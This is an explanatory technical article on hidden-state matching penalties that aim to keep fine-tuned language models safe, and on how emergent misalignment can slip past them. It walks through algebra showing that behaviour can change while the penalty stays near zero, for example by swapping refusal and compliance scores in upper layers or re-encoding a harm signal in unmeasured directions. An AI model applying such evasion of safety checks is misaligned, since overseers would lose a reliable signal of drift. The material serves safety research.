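# How training gets around penalties that match a model's hidden states to a frozen reference

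## What hidden-state matching is and what it is meant to prevent

Hidden-state matching trains a neural network further while keeping part of its internal computation close to that of an earlier, unchanged copy. The network is usually a large language model that a developer has already aligned to answer helpfully and refuse harmful requests. Further training, perhaps to write better code or answer legal questions, can weaken this behavior. To limit that, the developer keeps the aligned model as a frozen reference, runs both models on the same text, and adds a matching penalty to the training loss (the number that training reduces). The penalty grows as the new model's hidden states, the vectors it computes internally, move away from those of the reference.

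Further training can severely weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the new data is harmless. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA2-7B a round of safety training and then trained it on ordinary mathematics word problems. Afterwards it complied with 66% of the harmful requests in three standard test sets.

### Hidden states and layers

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

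*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each transformer layer as reading from a running vector, computing something, and adding the result back in. It calls this running sum the residual stream. Attention layers copy information from one token's stream into another's, and the layers between them (MLPs) work on each token separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every possible next token, and those scores become probabilities.

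The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Layers can therefore store different information in different subspaces without interference, and that information stays until another layer removes it. The stream is also the only channel between layers, so two models with identical hidden states for every token at some layer, and identical weights above that layer, must produce identical outputs. Hidden-state matching relies on a looser version of this fact, since the hidden states match only approximately and only at some layers, and the weights above are usually still in training.

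### What fine-tuning and LoRA change

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight, which for a large model is expensive. Much of the research on anchoring instead uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. Take one weight matrix W₀ of the original model. LoRA leaves it frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W₀. The layer then computes

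h = W₀x + BAx

where x is the layer's input. The inner dimension of B and A, the rank, is small. For GPT-3 a rank of one or two could be enough where the full matrix had rank 12,288, and the number of trainable parameters could fall by a factor of 10,000. B starts at zero, so at the first step the adapted model and the original are the same function.

Hidden states change during LoRA training even though the original weights are frozen, because the term BAx shifts the layer's output and every later layer then works on shifted input. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) points out that with LoRA one can get the reference hidden states by switching the adapter off and running the same model again, with no second copy in memory.

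### Emergent misalignment

Most experiments that test these anchors on language models test them against emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful or flawed dataset. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with hidden security holes and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

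Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended the result to bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 user requests about car maintenance, paired them with wrong answers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the pairs. Then they asked both models for ten ideas for making money quickly. The original model suggested freelance work, while the fine-tuned model began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Training on correct advice in the same domains had no such effect. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers also produced the misaligned behavior.

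Two studies give reason to expect that intervening on hidden states could prevent this. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's middle-layer hidden states before and after the bad training, using a sparse autoencoder (a learned dictionary that rewrites a hidden state as a few active features). They identified one feature, which they named the "toxic persona", whose direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned when added to its hidden states. Subtracting that direction from the misaligned models suppressed the behaviour. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, intervened during training. He extracted a small subspace associated with bad personas from an untouched Qwen2.5-14B model and removed it from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size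 changed nothing. This is good evidence that the broad change occurs through hidden states, at least in that model. It is weaker support for matching whole hidden states, because Nadaf knew which directions to remove, and a general matching penalty does not target specific directions.

Misalignment is also less uniform than the bank-robbery example suggests. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and found a consistent effect across random seeds in only two, both above 200 billion parameters. The effect tended to appear late, after the model had mostly learned the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task learning. Bad advice seems to be a stronger trigger than insecure code in small models. With the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, Kaczér and colleagues measured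 about 4% misaligned answers after training on insecure code and 25% after bad legal advice, compared with 0.08% before any fine-tuning. A run that would have shown little misalignment without an anchor is therefore a poor test of whether the anchor works.

### Three places to anchor a model

Long before language models, machine-learning researchers studied a similar problem called catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a second task loses the first. One family of remedies adds a penalty for departing from the old network. The survey *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (Guo, Zeng et al., 2025) divides these penalties into those on parameters and those on features, which include both internal vectors and output scores. A penalty can therefore apply to parameters, internal vectors or output scores.

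The first is the weights, and the simplest penalty on them is the squared distance between the new weights and the old. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) refines this by penalising changes more heavily for the weights that mattered most to the earlier task. But distance between weights is a poor guide to change in behaviour. Two sets of weights can be far apart and compute nearly the same thing, while Kaczér and colleagues cite work in which a rank-one adapter in a few layers was enough to cause emergent misalignment.

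Anchoring the outputs avoids this problem. A KL penalty compares the two models' probabilities for the next token. If the trained model gives token i the probability pᵢ and the reference gives it qᵢ, one common form is

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

which is zero only when the two distributions agree. Such penalties are standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, as *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. They can be effective: in Kaczér and colleagues' bad-legal-advice runs, a KL penalty cut misaligned answers from 25% to 2%. But a new task often consists precisely in giving different outputs. When the same researchers taught a model arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped around, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy and the KL-penalised model stayed at 1% or below. (On question answering in Faroese, a more realistic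 task, the penalty did no harm.) Wang and Ouyang (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, try to reduce the conflict by matching the reference's confidence only on safety-related tokens.

Matching hidden states seems like a compromise between constraining a model's weights and constraining its outputs. It constrains how the model arrives at an answer, but the weights can change freely as long as the hidden states stay roughly the same. If the matched layer is below the top, the layers above it can still learn to produce new outputs from those states.

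Alssum and colleagues tried all three on the same safety-trained LLaMA2-7B, using harmless data. Their hidden-state anchor matched only the last hidden state. Their output anchor, known as dark experience replay (DER), matched stored output scores on a small set of safety examples.

| Anchor | Harmful compliance after maths training | Maths accuracy | Harmful compliance after code training | Code accuracy |
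|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Weights (EWC) | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Last hidden state | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Outputs on safety examples (DER) | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

The weight anchor performs worst, because it either gives little protection or greatly reduces the model's skill. The gap between the last two rows is harder to interpret, because DER used safety prompts throughout training, while the hidden-state anchor used only the user's data. Some of DER's advantage may come from those prompts rather than from where the anchor is applied.

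*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that drift in either the weights or the hidden states can lead to harmful outputs, so it constrains both.

### The matching loss and its origin

In general form, the loss for hidden-state matching is

L(θ) = T(θ) + λ · D(θ)

D(θ) = average over inputs x of Σ ‖h(x, ℓ, t; θ) − h(x, ℓ, t; θ₀)‖²

Here θ stands for the weights being trained and θ₀ for those of the frozen reference. T is the task loss, which falls as the model learns the new data. h(x, ℓ, t; θ) is the hidden state for token t at layer ℓ when the model reads input x, and the sum covers the layers and tokens the designer chose to anchor. The penalty strength λ sets how much a unit of squared distance counts relative to a unit of task loss. Its value means little by itself, because the size of D depends on how many layers and tokens are included and whether their distances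 are summed or averaged.

At the first training step the two models are identical, so D and its gradient are both zero. The penalty therefore has no effect until the task loss has moved the hidden states, and from then on it pulls them back in proportion to the distance.

Matching internal vectors began as a way to make networks smaller. In *FitNets*, Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014) trained a thin, deep "student" network to imitate a wider "teacher". Very deep students did not train well by imitating the teacher's outputs alone, so they first trained the lower half of the student to predict the teacher's middle layer, using a squared-distance loss. Because the two layers had different widths, a small extra network translated between them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a student with about 2.5 million parameters reached 91.6% accuracy, against 90.2% for its teacher with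 about 9 million. Romero and colleagues also warned that matching a deeper layer of the student leaves it less flexible.

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, used the same kind of loss to preserve a model's existing features. The teacher was a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, so the widths matched and no mapping between them was needed. They studied CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and found that fine-tuning it on satellite photographs made it worse at recognising other things, such as traffic signs and handwritten digits. They called this problem concept forgetting. To measure it, they froze the fine-tuned network, trained a linear classifier on its features for each of the other tasks, and compared the accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the original network's features.

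LDIFS, named for ℓ₂ distance in feature space, penalises a network during training for moving its features away from those of the original network. It was motivated by two findings. Penalising weight distance reduced forgetting, and the networks that forgot most had also drifted furthest in their features. After training on satellite images, average accuracy on eight other tasks fell by 3.75 percentage points with no penalty and by 0.85 with the weight penalty, but rose by 1.32 with LDIFS. Accuracy on the satellite images stayed above 98% in all three cases. Matching features from several depths worked much better than matching the last layer alone. Although the penalty used only satellite images, features for other kinds of image also stayed close to the original.

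These results are strong for Mukhoti and colleagues' purpose, which was not to keep a language model safe. A linear classifier on frozen features tests whether the features still contain the information it needs, which is very nearly what a feature penalty protects. Alignment depends on what the model does with that information, and a model may represent that a request is harmful and still comply. Kaczér and colleagues applied LDIFS to language models by matching the residual stream at every fifth layer and every token. At the penalty strength they chose, it barely reduced emergent misalignment. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that the method also preserves whatever the reference contains, including biases and other unwanted behavior.

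### Penalty and constraint

An anchor penalty discourages a model's hidden states from moving but does not hold them in place. Suppose that moving a hidden state a small distance d in some direction lowers the task loss by g·d, while the penalty adds λd². The total loss is lowest at d = g/(2λ). Doubling λ halves this distance but never brings it to zero, and if the training data then doubles g, the distance doubles again. A hard constraint would instead forbid any solution with D above a fixed limit, however much that solution lowered the task loss.

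Some methods in this field do impose hard constraints. Nadaf's projection removes the persona component from the residual stream at every step, however much this harms task performance. Another method, averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM), constrains the training updates. Alssum and colleagues kept a small store of safety examples and, whenever an update would have raised the loss on them, subtracted the part that would have raised it. For small steps, this prevents the average loss on the stored examples from rising, but it guarantees nothing about other prompts. With harmless mathematics data, A-GEM held harmful compliance to 0.9%, but when a tenth of the training data was harmful, compliance rose to 16.6%.

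Their hidden-state penalty failed more abruptly. The model complied with 2.7% of harmful requests when a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful, and with 55.6% when a fifth was. The lower figure deserves some caution, because the compliance rates reported for this penalty on harmless data and on one-tenth-harmful data are the same to the decimal for all three tasks. The harmful examples may have given the model enough incentive to move its hidden states despite the penalty, in which case the penalty would have risen and a larger λ might have helped. Alternatively, the behaviour may have changed in a way that the penalty barely registered, and then a designer watching D would have seen nothing wrong. Compliance rates alone cannot show which happened. Anyone who relies on such a penalty therefore needs to know what can change in a model while the penalty stays low.

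## What a matching penalty leaves free to change

A matching penalty can stay at zero while a model's behaviour changes completely. The change can occur in layers above the anchor, in directions the penalty does not measure, or on inputs outside the anchor set. It can also come from hidden-state movements too small to raise the penalty much. Each of these gaps follows from a few lines of algebra. The worked examples use hypothetical numbers.

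### Layers above the anchor

Split the weights at the anchored layer ℓ. Let θ_below hold the embeddings and every layer up to ℓ, and let θ_above hold everything later, including the output matrix. Write H for the complete set of hidden states at layer ℓ, one vector per token. Then

H = F(x; θ_below)

output = G(H; θ_above)

The penalty D compares H with the reference's hidden states and nothing else, so it depends only on θ_below, and

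∂D/∂θ_above = 0

The penalty therefore adds nothing to the gradient for the upper layers, however large λ is. It can still affect them indirectly. If a strong penalty keeps the lower layers from learning the task, the upper layers have more task loss left to reduce, and they may change more than they would without the penalty.

When a penalty matches several layers, it doesn't constrain anything above the highest one. Kaczér and colleagues matched every fifth layer. In a 32-layer model, that spacing would put the last matched layer at layer 30 and leave the final two layers and the output matrix unconstrained. Matching the last layer constrains every layer below it, but hidden states at unmatched layers can still change if the effects cancel before the last layer.

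Matching guarantees the same output as the reference on a given input only in the case already mentioned, where every token's state at layer ℓ exactly equals the reference's and every later weight is frozen. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) rely on the same fact in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* when they note that the last state is a deterministic function of the hidden states at any earlier layer.

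The states must match at every token because attention in the upper layers copies information between tokens. If an earlier token's state has changed, the answer can change even when the last token's state matches. No attention remains after the last layer, so a token's state there fixes that token's output. The guarantee also covers only one input at a time. A match on a prompt fixes the probabilities for the first token of the reply, but once that token is added to the input, its state has to match too.

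If the upper layers are trainable, the guarantee no longer holds. The simplest upper part scores a refusal as a·h and a compliant reply as b·h, where h is the matched hidden state. If training swaps the vectors a and b, every hidden state stays the same and D is exactly zero, but the model scores compliance higher wherever it used to score refusal higher.

Real upper layers would have to learn something less crude, but the matched states probably contain the information they need. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that in a standard transformer, with random initialisation and ordinary gradient training, two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models. The upper layers can therefore in principle compute any function of the prompt from the states they receive, but their limited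 depth restricts what they can compute in practice. Two layers can do much less with a tangled representation than twenty can, so an anchor near the top should leave less room for change than one in the middle, even though neither removes information.

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* derives the same gap for a single layer. Let the layer compute y = f(Wh), with original weights W₀ and original input h₀. For small changes, the output moves by approximately

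Δy ≈ f′(W₀h₀) ⊙ (W₀Δh + ΔW h₀)

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Matching the layer's input makes Δh small and removes the first term. The second term remains, because nothing limits ΔW. This is correct for a layer directly above an anchor. If the designer also matches that layer's output on the same data, ΔW h₀ has to be small as well, and the gap moves up to the next unanchored layer.

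The paper goes further and argues that preserving safety requires limiting both Δh and ΔW. This part of the argument is weaker because it rests on an upper bound for the drift, and drift can be small even when the bound is large. The paper's own method allows large weight changes as long as they have almost no effect on a chosen set of harmful prompts.

A harmless example suggests that gradient descent readily moves a change out of a penalised layer. In *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026) noticed that the final layer of many language models turns the hidden state through a much larger angle than the middle layers do. They wanted to train models without this jump, but penalising only the final layer moved it to the layer before. They therefore penalised all layers, with heavier weights towards the top. Their penalty compares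 a layer's input with its output and involves no frozen reference, so it is only an analogy for an anchor.

Freezing the upper layers would close this gap, at some cost to what the model can learn. The other gaps remain even then.

### Directions the penalty does not measure

A designer may not want to hold the whole hidden state. Suppose the state has d dimensions and the penalty covers only k of them. Collect the k directions as perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, u_k, and let δ be the difference between the new hidden state and the reference's. The penalty is

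D = (u₁·δ)² + … + (u_k·δ)²

which is zero whenever δ is perpendicular to all k directions. Those movements form a space of d − k dimensions. With d = 4,096 and k = 10, the model can move in 4,086 dimensions at no cost. (If the chosen directions overlap, so that some are combinations of others, k counts only the independent ones.)

Penalties on selected directions can leave even more room than this count suggests. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise a small set of sparse autoencoder latents, and only when a latent moves in the direction they associate with misalignment. Each latent can still move the opposite way without penalty, so no dimension is completely closed. The penalty also applies only to the tokens of the reply, which leaves the states of the prompt tokens free to change. These choices are deliberate, since the aim is to block one kind of change and let the model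 learn everything else.

The number of free dimensions is a poor measure of risk on its own, because most directions may have little effect on the behaviour. Let w be the gradient of some output score with respect to the hidden state. A small movement δ then changes the score by about w·δ. If w lies entirely within the ten penalised directions, movement in the other 4,086 dimensions has no first-order effect on the score. Ten directions picked at random would contain, on average, only 10/4,096 of w's squared length, or about 0.2%. Directions chosen for their effect on behaviour can contain far more, as Nadaf's experiment with the persona subspace suggests.

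Unfortunately, w depends on the upper layers. If those layers are trainable, w can rotate during training, and a direction that had no effect on refusals at the start may have a large one later. This makes re-encoding possible. Suppose the reference represents "this request is harmful" along u₁, and its upper layers refuse when u₁·h is large. A fine-tuned model could keep u₁·h exactly as it was, write a new signal along an unpenalised direction v, and learn to score refusal as

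u₁·h − c(v·h)

If c(v·h) is large enough, the model complies with the request. Every penalised coordinate still matches the reference, and a probe along u₁ would still indicate that the model recognises the request as harmful.

Penalising all d dimensions removes the free directions at that layer for the tokens and inputs in the anchor set. The state can still change there because the penalty weight λ is finite.

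### Small movements with large effects

Suppose the whole hidden state is under penalty and the upper layers are frozen. Training would still like to raise one score, say the score for complying minus the score for refusing. Let g be the reduction in task loss for each unit by which that score rises. Training then minimises

−g(w·δ) + λ‖δ‖²

This is the earlier balance between g·d and λd², now with a direction, and its minimum is at

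δ = gw/(2λ)

The state moves along w, the direction that changes the score most for a given distance. The score rises by w·δ = g‖w‖²/(2λ).

If g = 1, ‖w‖ = 10 and λ = 10, the hidden state moves a distance of 10/20 = 0.5 and the score rises by 100/20 = 5. The score is a logit, so adding 5 multiplies the odds of complying by e⁵, or about 148. A model that complied with 1% of such requests would now comply with about 60%.

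On most measures the movement would look negligible. If the original state has length 100 and moves at right angles to itself, the cosine similarity between old and new is

100/√(100² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.99999

which is an angle of less than a third of a degree. High cosine similarities of this sort also turn up in measurements on fine-tuned models, and they are weak evidence that an anchor has preserved anything.

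The direction of the movement matters more than its distance. A movement of the same length in a random direction of a 4,096-dimensional space would typically change the score by about 10 × 0.5/√4,096, or 0.08. The penalty is 2.5 for both movements. Training follows the gradient of the task loss, so it moves the hidden states in the effective direction rather than a random one.

The example exaggerates the change by assuming that the reward for raising the score never shrinks. Under cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the reward shrinks as the model gets closer to the target. With only two possible replies, g equals one minus the probability of the target reply. If we solve the same problem with that g, the score rises by about 3.6 and compliance goes from 1% to about 27%, which is a smaller change but still not safe.

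A larger λ helps here. In the linear version, the designer would need λ = 500 to keep the score from rising by more than 0.1. But the right value depends on ‖w‖², which a designer who looks only at distances does not know.

If the penalty covers only some directions, a larger λ may not help at all. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates and w = (6, 8), which again has length 10. When the penalty covers both coordinates with λ = 10, the solution is δ = (0.3, 0.4) and the score rises by 6 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.4 = 5. If the penalty covers only the first coordinate, moving the second by 0.625 also raises the score by 8 × 0.625 = 5, with no penalty. Raising λ to a million would hold the first coordinate almost still but have no effect on the second. In the linear version, the second coordinate would never stop moving. In a real run, it would stop only when moving it further no longer reduced the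 task loss.

| Movement (λ = 10) | Distance | Penalty | Typical change in score | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along w, both coordinates penalised | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 148 |
| Random direction, all 4,096 dimensions penalised | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| Second coordinate, only the first penalised | 0.625 | 0 | 5 | 148 |

The movement is larger in the last row than in the first. A designer who recorded the distance over the whole state, not just the penalised part, would at least see that the state had moved.

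Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, give the general form of this result. They consider changes to the weights, Δθ, and measure drift by the KL divergence from the reference model's outputs. For small changes the drift is approximately ½Δθᵀ F Δθ, where the matrix F records how much drift each direction of change produces. If γ is the gradient of the task loss, the best update within a fixed drift budget is proportional to

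−F⁻¹γ

Multiplying by the inverse of F makes the update larger in directions where drift is penalised less. The same holds for a hidden-state penalty that weights some directions more than others. The formula requires a penalty on drift in every direction. The two-coordinate example leaves one direction unpenalised, so it has no finite solution.

Yuan and colleagues also found that the choice of which layers to train has large practical effects. They trained Qwen3-8B on 300,000 science questions paired with bare answers. With ordinary fine-tuning, drift rose throughout the run, while average reasoning performance first fell and never substantially exceeded its starting level. Training only selected layers on the same kind of data improved the target task and preserved reasoning and general ability.

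### Inputs outside the anchor set

Even a perfect match on the anchor inputs leaves most of a layer's weights undetermined. Consider one linear map inside a layer, y = Wh, and let the columns of X be the hidden states that reach it on the anchor inputs. A weight change ΔW leaves every anchor output alone if

ΔW X = 0

Suppose the anchor states span 500 of 4,096 dimensions. The condition restricts how ΔW acts on those 500 dimensions but not on the other 3,596, which make up the anchor set's null space, the directions in which its states have no component. If the map also has 4,096 outputs, about 14.7 million of its 16.8 million degrees of freedom remain. When a new input h′ has a component in the null space, its output changes by ΔW h′, and the penalty does not limit the size of that change.

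All the maps in the network can change in their null spaces at once. If the first map gives the same outputs on the anchor inputs, the next map receives the same inputs as before. If that map's weights have also changed only in its own null space, its outputs also stay the same, and so on to the top. The penalty is then exactly zero at every layer and every token for any λ. Freezing some of the layers would only limit where the weights can change.

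Whether training uses this freedom depends on the task data. The gradient for W is a sum of terms e xᵀ, where x is an input to the map and e is the error signal at its output. Plain gradient descent can therefore change W only along directions that occur in the task inputs. If the designer anchors the model on the task data, every such direction is also an anchor direction, and training leaves the null space untouched. This may partly explain why Mukhoti and colleagues' penalty on satellite images also kept features for other images close to the original. If the anchor set consists of safety prompts and the task is mathematics, the task inputs can easily contain directions that the safety prompts lack.

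The restriction can also fail with the Adam optimiser or LoRA. Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so its updates need not stay within the span of the inputs. LoRA multiplies its trained matrix B by a matrix A that starts out random, so A responds to directions that never occurred in training.

Some researchers in continual learning, where a network learns one task after another, use the null space on purpose to keep new tasks from disturbing old ones. Gradient projection memory, an influential method, removes from each gradient the part that lies along the old tasks' inputs. Pham, Vepakomma and Horváth (2026), in *Learning in the Null Space*, build the restriction into the weights. They find the directions in which all earlier inputs to a layer vary very little and write the update as ΔW = UV, where U contains these directions and stays fixed, and V is trainable.

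The method relies on low variation because real data rarely leave an exact null space. A few hundred prompts contain more tokens than a layer has dimensions, and their hidden states usually have some small component in every direction. The algebra has to become a matter of degree. If uᵢ are the principal directions of the anchor states and σᵢ the corresponding singular values, which measure how strongly the states vary in each, then the total squared change in the anchor outputs is

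‖ΔW X‖² = Σᵢ σᵢ² ‖ΔW uᵢ‖²

Changing the weights along a direction with a hundredth of the largest singular value adds only a ten-thousandth as much to the penalty as an equal change along the direction with the largest. A big enough change along such a direction will still disturb the anchors, so Pham and colleagues need two limits. Their bound on the disturbance to any old input is the product of the variation threshold, the overall size of the old inputs, and the size of V, which they keep small with weight decay.

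The same idea has spread to language models. *AlphaEdit* (2024) uses it to change individual facts, projecting each weight update so that the update does not affect a sample of knowledge to preserve. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the projection in reinforcement learning to keep safety training from disturbing general abilities. If this method can add safety behaviour without changing a model's responses to general inputs, it can presumably add unwanted behaviour too.

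Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined AlphaEdit's projection on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *FisherEdit*. Only a few dozen directions varied enough to exceed its default threshold, far fewer than the illustrative figure of 500 occupied dimensions. Almost all of the space was therefore free, and the projection left nearly every update unchanged. Switching it off had little effect on how well the edits worked or how much they changed other facts. Most of the protection came from a separate penalty on the size of the update.

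A stricter threshold protected unrelated facts better, but the edits succeeded much less often. Yang and colleagues explain that the directions that carry old knowledge also carry information the new edit needs. The same conflict applies to an anchor, because each direction the designer counts as occupied becomes less available for the task.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, tested how many edits the protection withstands. They note that AlphaEdit computes its null space once, from a fixed sample, so the guarantee covers only that sample. Performance held for 3,000 successive edits, as the original work had reported, but deteriorated after about 5,000. Large-scale editing also damaged the models' refusal behaviour. They conclude that the null-space protection works, but only within limits. Given what Yang and colleagues found, the accumulated size of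 the updates may explain the decline just as well as any limit of the null space.

The best evidence that the choice of anchor inputs matters comes from a safety method. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on mathematics problems mixed with 10% unsafe examples. They projected the LoRA updates to keep the model's internal outputs unchanged on a set of harmful prompts, which served as anchors. The trained model gave unsafe replies to 3.6% of unseen malicious prompts, compared with 52% without the projection. The unsafe rate was 24.8% with 120 anchor prompts and settled at 4% to 6% with more than about 220.

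This is encouraging, because the algebra provides no guarantee about unseen prompts. A few hundred harmful prompts apparently cover most of the directions that other harmful prompts use. It is less clear that they would cover emergent misalignment, which appears in answers to innocent questions, because those questions may produce hidden states quite unlike those from harmful requests.

### Similar representations and different functions

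The gaps above are instances of a more general fact about neural networks, which Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly for a simple case. They studied a network with two linear layers,

y = W₂W₁x

where h = W₁x is the hidden state. Such a network can represent only linear functions, but its complete set of solutions to a task can be written down. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ changes every hidden state and leaves every output the same. The freedom is so great that they could choose a solution whose hidden states, when plotted, form the shape of an elephant. In the other direction, the same hidden states can support different functions, because W₂ can change while W₁ stays fixed.

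They checked the first half of this in a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activations on 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted label for any image in the training set.

Because different representations can support the same function, a matching penalty discourages some harmless changes, and a high D does not prove that behaviour has changed. The same representation can also support different functions, which is more dangerous because D can be zero even after the behaviour is gone.

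Braun and colleagues mostly compare representations by the similarities between pairs of inputs, which stay the same if the whole space rotates. A matching penalty compares coordinates directly, so it does not allow rotations. In their network, an exact match on the anchor inputs would fix what W₁ does in every direction those inputs span. It would still leave W₂ free to change (the gap above the anchored layer), along with W₁ in directions outside that span (the gap in input coverage).

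They found that representation is tied more closely to function when a network has to keep working despite random noise in its weights. The best solutions then all have the same pattern of similarities between inputs, which the training data determine. Requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noisy inputs does not have this effect. Training with noise in the weights might therefore make hidden-state matching more trustworthy.

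Matching the representation would not be enough to fix which answer the network gives. The formula for the pattern depends on how the target outputs vary across inputs, not on which output unit carries which answer. If the units for "refuse" and "comply" are exchanged, the noise-robust solution keeps exactly the same representation and only W₂ changes. This is the exchange of a and b from the layer argument, and it is possible even in the most constrained networks that Braun and colleagues describe.

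Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call two representations functionally similar if both contain the same information about the correct answer, so that a perfect decoder could do equally well with either. They prove that networks with similar representations are functionally similar in this sense on every task that depends only on the input. But they state that the networks' own later layers need not give the same predictions. Their result therefore doesn't rule out the network with the exchanged outputs, which passes their test because its representations still contain all the information needed for a refusal.

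Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem makes the unrestricted version of this definition almost useless for telling models apart. If nearly every transformer's hidden states identify the prompt, then nearly any two transformers contain the same information about it, and an aligned model counts as functionally similar to its misaligned descendant. Almudévar and Ortega avoid this by limiting the reader, for example to linear functions, which makes the comparison informative again. But it still measures what the best reader of that kind could extract from the hidden states, while the model's behaviour depends on what its own upper layers extract.

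## Setting the strength of the penalty and checking that it binds

A matching penalty can fail because training used one of these gaps, or because λ was too small to affect training much. Raising λ helps only in the second case.

A hidden-state penalty binds if the hidden states end training closer to the reference's than they would have without it. A penalty that binds can still fail to preserve the model's behaviour, so hidden-state distance and behaviour need separate measurements.

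### A direct test on emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on four datasets, each with 5,400 training examples. One dataset contained insecure code, and the other three contained subtly harmful answers to legal, medical and security questions. They applied their hidden-state penalty, LDIFS, to every fifth layer.

After training, each model answered 24 general questions, and a second language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Each model also answered 30 held-out questions from the training domain, to test whether it had learned the narrow task.

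The table compares LDIFS with the KL penalty, persona-vector steering and interleaving. Persona-vector steering adds a fixed direction associated with a persona to the hidden states at layer 20 during training, so that training is less likely to build that shift into the weights. Interleaving adds harmless instruction-following examples to the training data, here 5% extra. Each cell gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, then the percentage in the training domain. An ideal defence would make the first number small and leave the second unchanged.

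| Defence | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 |
| LDIFS (λ = 1) | 3.6 / 53.0 | 26.8 / 22.0 | 20.2 / 51.3 | 24.4 / 17.7 |
| KL penalty (λ = 0.1) | 0.4 / 25.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 |
| Persona vector | 0.1 / 51.3 | 1.0 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 29.7 | 1.8 / 6.2 |
| Interleaving | 0.6 / 51.7 | 2.3 / 21.2 | 4.4 / 52.0 | 1.4 / 17.2 |

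LDIFS made no clear difference on any of the four datasets. The KL penalty cut general misalignment by at least 90% on all of them, but it also reduced what the model learned in the training domain by between a third and three-fifths. Persona vectors reduced this learning similarly, except on code. Interleaving preserved almost all of it, but raised the share of incoherent answers on the security data from 19% to 26%. The success of these other methods helps to interpret the LDIFS result because it shows that the misalignment was preventable in this setup.

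Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. For example, the same KL setting on the legal data gives 2.2% in one table and 3.0% in another.

Kaczér and colleagues also varied λ over a hundredfold range. On the legal data, the two penalties behaved very differently:

| λ | LDIFS, general | LDIFS, legal | KL, general | KL, legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26.8% | 21.5% | 23.5% | 22.1% |
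| 0.03 | 26.0% | 21.4% | 18.4% | 19.6% |
| 0.1 | 26.9% | 20.4% | 3.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 25.3% | 22.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| 1.0 | 26.8% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

As λ rises, the KL penalty first suppresses the general misalignment and then the narrow task as well. LDIFS shows no trend. Across all four datasets, misalignment was slightly higher than with no penalty in 13 of the 20 LDIFS runs. In the medical and security runs, misalignment was lowest at λ = 1, which could be the first sign of an effect or just noise. Kaczér and colleagues reported λ = 1 for LDIFS because it was the largest value they had tried and the results barely depended on λ.

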